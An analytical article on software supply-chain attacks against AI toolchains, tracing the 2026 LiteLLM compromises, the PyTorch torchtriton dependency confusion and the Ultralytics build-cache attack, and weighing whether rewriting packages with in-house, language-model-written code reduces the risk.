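# Replacing third-party packages in AI toolchains with small in-house code: effects on supply-chain risk, and the risks of code written by language models

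## How a package becomes a way in

A software package is reusable code that its authors publish under a name and version number for others to build on. Most packages are in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can download them and almost anyone can upload. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) report nearly 900,000 projects on PyPI alone.

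A project that needs a package in order to build or run has a dependency on it. Dependencies save a great deal of work, but they also mean that the project runs code by people its developers have never met, and attackers have learned to plant malicious code in packages. A supply-chain compromise occurs when malicious code reaches a project through something the project trusts, such as a package or a build tool. Singla and Davis (2026) cite a count by the security company Sonatype of more than 1.23 million known malicious packages across the major registries, more than 454,000 of them newly identified in 2025. The count does not measure the number of victims, and many of the packages may never have fooled anyone.

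Software for building and running AI systems depends on many packages. To reduce the risk of malicious code, some developers have removed packages and written the functions they need in-house, often with a language model. Whether this helps depends a good deal on how malicious code gets in, starting with what happens when a package is installed.

### What happens during an installation

Suppose a developer types `pip install tea`, where tea is an imaginary package from pip's *Dependency Resolution*. Pip, Python's usual installer, first looks up the name in the registry. Whoever registered the name first controls it, and the lookup doesn't check whether that is the person or company the developer has in mind.

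Pip then chooses a version of tea, taking the newest unless the developer asks for a particular one. It looks up which packages tea needs (hot-water, spoon and cup, among others), takes the newest version of each, and repeats the process for the packages those need. If two versions are incompatible, it tries an older version of one of them. Packages installed only because another dependency needs them are called transitive dependencies, and the developer may not know they are there. When the programmer Simon Willison used pip to list everything that two tools need, the resulting file had 519 lines, with several lines for each package (Willison, 2026).

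Because installers default to new versions, if an attacker published one ten minutes ago, the next unrestricted installation will fetch it.

Code from a package can then run at three different moments. The earliest is installation. Python packages come in a source format, which may run a setup script during installation, as *Use “pip install” safely* explains, and a prebuilt format, which does not. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip sometimes has to build a source package to find out what it depends on, so the package's code can run before pip has determined which packages to install. npm used to carry a greater risk because it ran install scripts from every package in the dependency tree. GitHub, which owns npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", in a statement that The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts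 by Default* (2026) quotes. Since version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, npm runs dependencies' install scripts only if the developer allows them.

The second moment is when Python starts. A package can install a small configuration file, ending in .pth, that Python reads at every startup and that can contain code. Warsaw (2026) notes in *PEP 829*, a Python design proposal, that recent supply-chain attacks have used these files, and sets out a three-year phase-out of the code in them from Python 3.15. Packages will instead name a function for Python to call at startup. Python's Steering Council, which decides on such changes, accepted *PEP 829* and asked for it to acknowledge that a malicious package can still run code at startup. The change makes it easier for an auditor to see which code will run.

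The third moment is import, when a program loads the package and Python runs the top-level code in its files. In all three cases, the code usually has the same permissions as the developer or server that started it, so it can read files and saved passwords and open network connections. npm's change therefore blocks only one of several ways in. GitHub reports that attackers favoured install scripts because they did not have to wait for anyone to use the package, so the change probably does slow them down.

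### Five ways to plant the code

The crudest method is typosquatting, which means giving a malicious package a name that looks like a real one. In 2019 PyPI removed jeIlyfish, which imitated the jellyfish library by replacing the first l with a capital I, and stole the keys developers use to log in to servers. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites a survey of PyPI that found thousands of malicious packages using typosquatting and similar deceptions.

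In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's internal one. Many companies keep internal packages on their own registry and set their installers to search both that registry and the public one. If the public copy has a higher version number, the installer may choose it. Even when the version numbers match, pip treats either copy as acceptable, according to its manual. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that he could run harmless test code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, by registering the names of internal packages.

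A developer who reads carefully has some chance of avoiding either of these, but much less when the attacker publishes under the right name from the right account. GitHub reports that attacks frequently begin with phishing, in which fake messages trick a package's maintainer into handing over login details. In September 2025, an attacker used such a message to get into the npm account of the developer Josh Junon. The attacker then published altered versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug, two small utilities that many JavaScript developers install without thinking about it.

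Sometimes the attacker is one of the package's maintainers. The best-known case is xz-utils, a set of compression tools present on nearly every Linux system, which one unpaid volunteer had maintained for years. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful patches, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the volunteer to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February and March 2024 released two versions containing a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands through OpenSSH, the remote-login service. OpenSSH does not itself need xz-utils, but several Linux distributions had modified it to load another library that did, so the backdoor reached it through a transitive dependency. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first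 bad version came out, because logins were taking about half a second too long. By then the bad versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux. A check of the publisher's identity would have passed, because the attack used a real maintainer's access rather than a stolen password or a fake package name.

The last route is through the build pipeline, the automated service that many projects use to test their code and publish releases. This service often holds publishing credentials. GitHub describes a common weakness in which the pipeline runs code from any outsider who proposes a change, with privileges meant for the project's own code. In August 2025, attackers exploited a workflow of roughly this kind at Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool. They obtained its publishing token and released versions of Nx that searched developers' machines for credentials.

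Attackers combine these routes. Malware in one package steals publishing credentials, which are then used to spread it to other packages. GitHub describes campaigns that reached hundreds of open-source projects this way. Counting packages therefore understates what a project trusts. Its dependency surface is all the outside packages it uses and all the accounts that can publish them.

### Compromise and vulnerability

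All five routes end with code that somebody planted on purpose. A vulnerability, by contrast, is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Log4Shell, for example, was a design flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that sat in legitimate releases for years before it was disclosed in 2021. People often call both supply-chain risks, but removing a package affects them differently.

Planted code tends to last a much shorter time than other vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that vulnerabilities in the packages these repositories use had existed for a median of 56.2 months before they were disclosed. Attackers who plant code, according to GitHub, rely on many projects picking up a malicious release before anyone notices. Updating quickly therefore helps protect a project from known vulnerabilities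 but can expose it to newly compromised releases.

The other difference is whether the project has to use the bad code for it to do harm. A flaw in a function that a program never calls is usually of little use to an attacker, but planted code can do damage from a package that nobody calls. Startup code, for example, runs "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used", according to Python's documentation.

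Removing a package prevents every future compromise through that package, provided no other dependency brings it back. It also removes the package's vulnerabilities, but the new code has its own, and these are harder to learn about. Security scanners mostly compare package names and versions with public lists of known flaws. In-house code isn't on those lists, so a clean scan after a replacement is weak evidence that the code is safe.

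### What an AI toolchain contains

The software around an AI model includes training libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which do the numerical work. Model gateways such as LiteLLM, which was compromised twice in 2026, pass an application's requests to models from several companies. Agent frameworks let a language model carry out tasks in steps by calling other programs. MCP servers are small programs that give an agent access to a tool or service through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

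MCP servers and similar add-ons are dependencies in a broader sense than packages. Agents can discover, install and invoke them at run time, as *AgentFlow* (2026) points out. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) treats an MCP server as a dependency without a package manager, because no common file declares it and by default the language model determines when its code is called. Only 37.2% of the 1,723 applications in the study required a person to approve a tool call before it ran. That figure is approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, but the error would have to be large for most of the applications to require approval.

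People usually give two reasons why attackers like AI tools. The first is that the tools hold credentials. A gateway needs a paid access key for every model provider it serves, and an agent that reads email or changes code needs permission to do so. Malicious code inside either program is therefore already close to credentials worth stealing. This seems right to me, though I am inferring it from how the programs work, not from measurements.

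The second reason is deep dependency trees, but the evidence doesn't fully support this claim. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) resolved the full trees of 50 popular packages in each of ten registries. The table shows the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies.

| Arafat's samples | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies, mean | 4.2 | 30.9 |
| Transitive dependencies, mean | 6.1 | 52.8 |
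| Ratio, mean | 1.50 | 4.32 |
| Ratio, median | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Largest total for one package | 57 | 785 |

Most AI tooling is in Python, where dependency trees are fairly shallow. A few extreme cases raise the npm average, which also includes packages that only a package's own developers need. Ding and Stevens cite Arafat for a median of 8 to 10 transitive packages per declared dependency, but the medians in Arafat's paper are far lower. Arafat attributes Python's modest numbers partly to its large standard library, the modules that ship with the language. This explanation is encouraging for anyone hoping to write replacements with the standard library, but the study did not test it.

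These were single packages, but an AI project combines many. The 52 repositories that Liu and colleagues studied used 388 different third-party packages, and those with a dependency file listed 11.9 entries on average. If each entry brought in as much as Arafat's average Python package, a project would install about 130 packages before removing duplicates. This crude estimate suggests that the exposure of AI projects comes at least as much from the number of packages they list as from the further packages each one brings in.

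Liu and colleagues also found that 25 of the 33 repositories with usable dependency files allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability, though this doesn't establish whether an attacker could have reached the flaw. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, accounted for 71% of the 890 vulnerabilities they collected, and all three are far too large to rewrite casually.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) studied 15 machine-learning containers, which are bundles of a program with everything it needs to run. They ran one task in each, recorded which files the task opened, and deleted the rest. Depending on the container, 36% to 80% of the bytes were unnecessary for the task, and the unnecessary files held 66% to 99% of the known vulnerabilities. The containers date from 2020 to 2022, and a different task would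 have needed different files. Most of the vulnerabilities came from general-purpose packages such as curl, not from the machine-learning libraries. Still, the result suggests that much of this code could be removed, sometimes without replacing it.

### The defences

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a dependency, ideally together with a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Pinning is not the default, and pip "does not perform any checks to protect against remote tampering" unless the developer turns them on, according to pip's *Secure installs*. In its strict mode, pip requires a hash for every package in the tree, because an attacker needs only one unchecked package. Pinning keeps out later changes, but if the pinned version is already bad, it also keeps that version in place.

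A release delay is a rule against installing any version released less than a set number of days ago, so that others have time to discover a malicious release. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes such a setting for Python tools, and Willison demonstrates one in pip. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, has waited three days by default since July 2026, except for security fixes.

Vendoring means copying a package's source code into one's own repository and maintaining it there. New releases, including malicious ones and ones with fixes, then reach the repository only when someone copies them in.

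The most thorough option is stdlib-only replacement, in which the developer removes the package and writes in-house code that does its work using only the standard library. No one can then change that code through a registry account. The developer still has to trust the standard library, which partly depends on outside code. Python's lzma module, for example, is a wrapper around the compression library from xz-utils.

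Singla and Davis describe replacement as moving trust from an outside maintainer to local checks of the new code. The value of this change depends on whether it lowers the risk of compromise, given that attackers choose which packages to target and developers can rewrite only some of them. It also depends on what new risk the replacement introduces when a language model writes it.

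## LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python model gateway from a company of the same name. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026 to steal credentials from the machines that installed them. Some users could have avoided both attacks by writing their own small client. That approach would not have protected LiteLLM's developers, because the attackers reached them through a build tool in March and a leaked key in October.

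### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

Each model provider expects requests in its own format, so a program written for OpenAI's models needs changes before it can use Anthropic's. LiteLLM lets the program send every request in OpenAI's format and translates it for the provider, as Botmonster Tech's *Route Ollama, vLLM, OpenAI through one LiteLLM API* (2026) explains. Developers can import LiteLLM as a library or run it as a proxy, a separate server that passes on requests from a whole organisation. The proxy also chooses a model for each request, switches to another if the first fails, and tracks spending.

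The LiteLLM proxy stores its owner's access keys for every provider (Tetrate, *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?*, 2026), so an attacker who gets into it can take them all at once.

LiteLLM is also widely used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts its installations at 15 to 20 million a week. Most are probably automated, since build systems often reinstall packages on every run, but build systems tend to hold credentials too.

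### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. Akamai (2026) traces the March attack to Trivy's GitHub repository, where a group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfigured workflow to steal an access token. About three weeks later, on March 19, the group used the token to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

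TeamPCP also altered a Trivy component that projects add to their GitHub pipelines. Projects usually request such a component by a version label, and anyone who controls the repository can move the label to different code. The group moved 76 of the component's 77 labels to malicious code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). A project that had stayed on an old version could still receive the malware, unless it had pinned the exact code by its hash.

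The altered scanner collected credentials from the pipelines that ran it. Over the next four days, TeamPCP used stolen credentials to spread malware through dozens of npm packages and through tools from Checkmarx, another security company. TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM on March 24.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), attributes the theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials to three weaknesses in its build pipeline. The pipeline downloaded the scanner Trivy without fixing a version, ran every step from scanning to publishing in one shared environment, and stored the credentials there as long-lived secrets that any step could read. Trivy didn't need the credentials, but malicious code inside it could take them. Pinning Trivy by its hash, or publishing from a separate environment, would probably have prevented the theft.

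The stolen credentials let the attackers upload straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's code review and release process. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in one of the proxy's files, so it ran only when a program loaded the proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth startup file, so installing it was enough to trigger the malware (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

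Besides model keys, the malware collected login keys for servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted all of this and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

### How a developer found it

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. McMahon found the malware by accident. At 10:58, six minutes after version 1.82.8 appeared, his code editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version as part of a set of 77 packages.

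A bug in the malware made it launch itself repeatedly. It started a second Python process, which read the same startup file and started a third, and so on. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) records about 11,000 processes by the time McMahon forced the laptop to restart at 11:09.

McMahon then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Its first analyses wrongly attributed the processes to ordinary developer tools and ruled out malware as the explanation for the suspicious code pattern. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 he traced the problem to LiteLLM's startup file with Claude Code's help. At 11:58 he had Claude Code download a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, confirmed that the copy contained the file, and wrote to PyPI. FutureSearch published a warning four minutes later.

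Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), someone using the owner's account closed the GitHub page where users were discussing the malware, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded the page with spam.

McMahon's own project was safe because its settings pinned LiteLLM to a much older version. The malicious copy came in only through the MCP server, whose settings allowed newer versions.

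### How long the malicious versions were available

Accounts differ on how long the two compromised versions were available. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked further installs. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gives a similar figure, but PyPI's own figure is more than three times as long.

| Account | Time before quarantine | Downloads of the bad versions |
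|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | no figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

PyPI's figure is almost certainly right. It puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, which is when McMahon wrote. FutureSearch's figure would put the quarantine at 11:25, but McMahon could still download the malware from PyPI half an hour later. The download counts are compatible if FutureSearch counted a shorter period.

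LiteLLM itself lists anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00, according to Dholakia and Jaff. The longer window is safer to use, because a developer who relied on the 40-minute figure could wrongly conclude that an installation at noon was clean.

### Who installed them

The attack reached people whose installations were unpinned, meaning the installer could download the newest version. PyPI compared downloads of the compromised versions with LiteLLM's usual rate, about 1,700 a minute, and estimated that 40% to 50% of all installations were unpinned.

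Many of those people got LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list it as a dependency, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. The analysis covered only direct dependencies, so it leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through one of those 2,337. A lock file, which records exact versions, can protect a package author's own builds, but anyone who installs the package gets whatever versions its published requirements allow, which may include a malicious one.

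Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because LiteLLM had built it from pinned dependencies that did not include the bad releases. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who had installed the code directly from GitHub were not affected either.

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK reported much larger numbers, with about 434,000 exposed build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, links these numbers to the malicious LiteLLM releases but writes only that the releases "may have exposed" the credentials.

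The victim figures cover the whole TeamPCP campaign, including Trivy, rather than LiteLLM alone. According to Corgea (2026), CloudSEK reconstructed who had been exposed from a dataset of secrets and build-system traces from across the campaign. StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations in the same disclosure, but its count starts on March 19, five days before anyone could have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. SOCRadar thinks many of the named organisations were probably exposed through Trivy.

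PyPI's download count supports the same conclusion. A pipeline normally has to download LiteLLM to be infected by it, but CloudSEK's pipeline count is more than three times PyPI's download count. Some companies keep local copies of packages, so one download can serve many pipelines, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Attackers also may not have used the credentials that were exposed. The August numbers are best read as a rough measure of how far the March campaign could have reached.

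### October: a key that nobody revoked

The second compromise began on May 27, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Colleagues soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

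LiteLLM had built the system to let agents propose changes to its code, which required access to GitHub. An account with limited permissions would have been enough, but the system used a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. On October 10 an attacker used the master key to enter the system and took the token, which gave full control over every LiteLLM repository. The attacker never had to pass a two-factor check, because GitHub issues such tokens after that check.

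Within hours the attacker had used LiteLLM's own build workflows to steal the tokens of two more engineers. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on the morning of October 21, the attacker switched the release pipeline's source from LiteLLM's repository to a lookalike whose name differed by a hyphen. The pipeline then published version 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and the matching Docker images six minutes later.

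Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

The malware again ran whenever Python started. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), it also took the provider keys from the proxy's database. This time the attack also spread through the official Docker image, which had been safe in March. The attacker's images carried labels such as "latest", so anyone who fetched the image by one of those labels got a malicious one. The malicious images did not reach people who had pinned an earlier image by its hash, or enterprise customers, who get their releases from a private registry.

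*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 470 a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in March. The rate may be lower because more users had pinned their versions, or because Wiz and PyPI counted downloads differently. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

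### What the March reforms stopped

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline. It separated publishing from testing and scanning, pinned the pipeline's tools, and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a particular pipeline publish with credentials that expire quickly, so there is no long-lived PyPI token to steal.

These measures seem to have closed the March route. The October attack, as Wang describes it, involved neither a malicious build tool nor a direct upload to PyPI. FutureSearch had argued in March that Trusted Publishing would force an attacker to compromise the GitHub workflow itself. The October attacker did this, although it is harder.

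LiteLLM's approval rules only delayed the attacker. The attacker first proposed the change to the release pipeline in the normal way, hoping it would pass as routine work, but could not get the necessary approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to get around the rules, which worked because the owner of a GitHub organisation can switch off its restrictions.

A second rule normally required one engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway. But that would have been another conspicuous change, which somebody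 might have spotted.

Signing did not help. A signature shows where a release was built, and LiteLLM acknowledged in a later post that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. In March, a careful user could at least have noticed that the new versions had no counterpart on GitHub, but in October a check of the publisher's identity would have passed, as with xz-utils. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a signing key, so there is no stored key to steal, though this would not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

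In both compromises, a credential had far more access than it needed and was stored where other software could read it. Approval rules offer little protection against an attacker who controls the account that sets them.

### Karpathy's proposal and the replies

The March attack drew a widely shared response from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to run AI at Tesla. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a newsletter article, quotes him calling such attacks "basically the scariest thing imaginable in modern software". He warned that any installation could bring in a poisoned package from deep in the dependency tree. He suggested using a language model to "yoink" simple functions, meaning to copy what they do into one's own code instead of importing a library.

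The proposal covers only simple functions. Developers used to import small libraries for these because writing and testing the code themselves took longer than it was worth, but a language model can now do much of that work in minutes. One developer who joined the discussion of the attack described recreating a poorly maintained library and uploading the result to PyPI within 90 minutes. However, anyone who installs the new package has to trust another stranger's account. Karpathy's version avoids this because the code stays in the project that uses it.

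Other developers preferred sandboxing, running code where it can reach only what it needs. They pointed out that a LiteLLM proxy in a container usually has no access to its owner's server keys or personal files, so malware inside it could steal much less. Unlike rewriting, sandboxing also limits the damage from packages that are too large to replace.

LiteLLM is hard to sandbox, however, because a gateway needs its provider keys and a network connection, which are among the things the attackers wanted. The owner can restrict the connection to the addresses of known model providers. That would probably have blocked the theft in both attacks, since the malware sent the stolen data to lookalike domains. A container is also a weak sandbox if it holds powerful credentials. When the March malware found an access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, it tried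 to read every secret in the cluster and install itself on each machine, according to FutureSearch.

MCP servers often run outside a sandbox. The one that infected McMahon's laptop ran with his permissions, and he had to assume the malware had taken his server keys, cloud credentials and passwords.

Some developers argued for waiting before installing new releases. PyPI also recommends this and gives three days as an example. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions in under three hours both times, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out.

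### Would a rewrite have helped?

A program that uses models from only one provider needs to put a question into the provider's format, send it over an encrypted connection with the access key, and read the answer. Python's standard library can do all of this, and a basic client takes a few dozen lines. Handling timeouts, retries and streamed answers takes more code, but a developer can test it against the real service. The zerodep project includes an HTTP client built with only the standard library. A program using such a client instead of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious code in March or October, regardless of how the attackers got in.

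LiteLLM's own experience supports this. On May 11, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the official Python package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM supports those models but reports that it was unaffected, because its code sends requests to Mistral directly and never imports the package. The code isn't limited to Python's standard library, since it sends the requests with httpx, a third-party package. But using one general-purpose package instead of many specialised ones left LiteLLM with fewer publishers to trust.

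The case for replacing LiteLLM with in-house code is weaker for someone who uses many providers. FutureSearch chose LiteLLM so that it could switch between models and balance quality, speed and cost. To replace it, the company would have to write translation code for each provider and update that code as the providers change their formats.

Replacing the proxy would be harder still, because the proxy controls who may use which keys, and the author of a replacement could easily repeat LiteLLM's own serious mistakes. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which could have let an attacker send commands to the database, and another flaw that could write access keys into logs in readable form. Tetrate counts at least six published vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that year and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists two of them as exploited.

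A rewrite also protects only the code that uses it. If McMahon had replaced LiteLLM in his main project, his laptop would still have been infected, because the MCP server depended on LiteLLM separately. FutureSearch had also made the MCP server and could have changed it, but most people can't change the packages and add-ons they install.

Rewriting the packages that LiteLLM imports would not have helped its developers in either attack. One attack came through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran but its product did not import. Trivy contained a malicious program before LiteLLM's own code was involved. Writing a scanner in-house would be a large job, and the better remedy was to keep Trivy from accessing the publishing credentials. The October attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM's developers had forgotten to revoke, and did not need a malicious package.

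The same limit applies to a user who had replaced LiteLLM with their own client. If that user's pipeline ran the altered Trivy in March, TeamPCP could have taken the pipeline's credentials five days before the first malicious version of LiteLLM came out.

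## PyTorch nightly, Ultralytics and postmark-mcp: which packages could have been rewritten

LiteLLM is easy to replace for some users and hard for others. Three older attacks on AI software involved packages that range more widely in how hard they are to replace. PyTorch, the training library, is far too big for its users to rewrite. In-house code could replace some of Ultralytics, an image-recognition package that runs on top of PyTorch. The third package, postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, was a single file of about 410 lines.

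### PyTorch nightly: an unclaimed name

The PyTorch team publishes nightly builds, which are daily snapshots of the version in development. In December 2022 the Linux nightlies depended on a package called torchtriton, which contained Triton, a compiler for programs that run on graphics processors. The team distributed torchtriton from its own package index and had not registered the name on PyPI.

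PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton. Somebody else registered that name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package, which pip began installing instead. PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly with pip between December 25 and December 30. The stable releases were unaffected. The attack used dependency confusion, which Birsan had demonstrated in 2021. PyTorch says pip chose the public copy because PyPI takes precedence over other indexes, but pip's manual describes no such ranking, so a higher version number is the more likely reason.

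The malicious program ran only when some code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed it may never have run it. When it did run, it collected the user's name, the machine's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. It also copied the user's Git settings, the folder that holds login keys for servers, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, but keys and passwords are much smaller.

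Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted all the data. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, and the uploader did not need to collect other people's private keys to show that an installer picked the wrong package. Anyone who had run the program still had to replace their keys.

The PyTorch team learned of the malicious package on the afternoon of December 30 and fixed the problem without changing any Triton code. It renamed the nightlies' dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also withdrew the nightly packages that still depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the torchtriton name to the team.

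The PyTorch team was already distributing torchtriton from its own index, but this did not protect users because the installer still looked the package up by name. A company that writes its own version of a removed package and shares it between teams as an internal package runs the same risk, because it creates a new name for an attacker to claim. A module in the project's own repository avoids this risk because the installer does not look it up by name.

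Attackers still use dependency confusion. Microsoft (2026) described 33 malicious npm packages in May 2026 that relied on it. One had the version number 100.100.100, to outrank any real internal package, and another used a plausible 3.5.22. Some listed web addresses that looked like a company's internal code and documentation sites, so a developer who glanced at the package's details would have seen nothing odd.

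### Why PyTorch stays

PyTorch does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers and calculates how to adjust a model's parameters during training. A minimal version of the second function takes about a hundred lines of Python, and students write one as an exercise. Most of PyTorch, however, is compiled code for each operation, in several number formats and for several kinds of processor. Much of that code calls libraries from chipmakers such as Nvidia. Python's standard library has no fast array arithmetic and no module for graphics processors, so a version in plain Python would be far too slow to train any but very small models.

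A language model could now write a good deal of the missing code, but someone would still have to check it on every chip the project uses, and the result would be another framework to maintain rather than a small module. Errors would also be hard to spot. A bug in an email client usually stops the email from arriving, but a small error in how a training library adjusts a model's weights may only make the model learn a little worse, and its developers could spend weeks blaming the data.

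Rewriting Triton alone would have been a smaller job, but it is a compiler, and few users of the nightlies could have written one. Most could have avoided the attack more easily by using a stable release. The rest could have specified exactly where pip should look for torchtriton, or checked its hash, although hash checks work poorly for nightly builds because the files change every day. If the malicious package went up on December 25, as the dates in the warning imply, a three-day delay on new releases would have blocked it only until December 28, two days before the team heard about it.

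### Ultralytics: two rounds in four days

Ultralytics is a company whose package of the same name trains and runs models that find objects in pictures. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of it on PyPI. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that these versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. This is less harmful than stealing every key on the machine, but the attacker could have put any code in the releases.

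Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 appeared on December 4 at 20:51 UTC and stayed up for about twelve hours. Version 8.3.42 followed on December 5 and stayed up for one hour. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that Ultralytics' "mitigation" release was compromised too. The developers had removed the bad version before finding out how the malicious code got in, so people who rushed to install the fix received malware again.

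The malicious code had come in through the build pipeline, which saved time by keeping a cache of files from one run for the next. The attacker tampered with the cache, and the release build picked up the code from there. A developer who read every line of the source on GitHub would not have found it. The "pwn request" in Snyk's title is a term for an attack on a pipeline that runs outsiders' proposed changes.

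The second round began on December 7 at 01:41 UTC with version 8.3.45, which stayed available for about eight hours. Version 8.3.46 came out the same day. This time the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI with a publishing token that nobody had revoked, instead of going through the pipeline.

### What the signed build records showed

Ultralytics was using Trusted Publishing, PyPI's system of short-lived credentials, and its pipeline produced attestations, which are signed records of the repository and workflow that built a file. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used these records during the attack.

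The first two malicious versions had valid attestations, so they had come from Ultralytics' real workflow. Investigators could rule out a stolen token and look for the malicious code in the repository or the build, and they later traced it to the cache. The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a direct upload with a token. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. PyPI lets projects keep tokens after adopting Trusted Publishing because some platforms do not support it.

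PyPI's provenance signing worked in the first round of the attack. It accurately recorded that Ultralytics' workflow had built the files, including the malware. The company's chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote in a security advisory that the attack "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", but the evidence supports William Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the system. Socket reports that Woodruff replied by pointing to the valid attestations and blaming poor security in Ultralytics' own pipeline.

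In the second round, an installer could have refused a release that lacked the attestations it had seen on earlier ones. Installers did not make that check, though PyPI expected that future tools would. In practice, the attestations helped investigators after people had installed the malware.

With version 8.3.48, Ultralytics split its publishing job into separate stages for checking, building, publishing and notifying, more than a year before LiteLLM made a similar change.

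### How much of Ultralytics could a user replace?

Someone who trains models with Ultralytics would have to rewrite a lot. The package handles the training data, measures the model's errors, and includes many small design choices that affect how well the model performs. A replacement using only Python's standard library is not feasible, because Ultralytics requires PyTorch and the standard library has no JPEG decoder.

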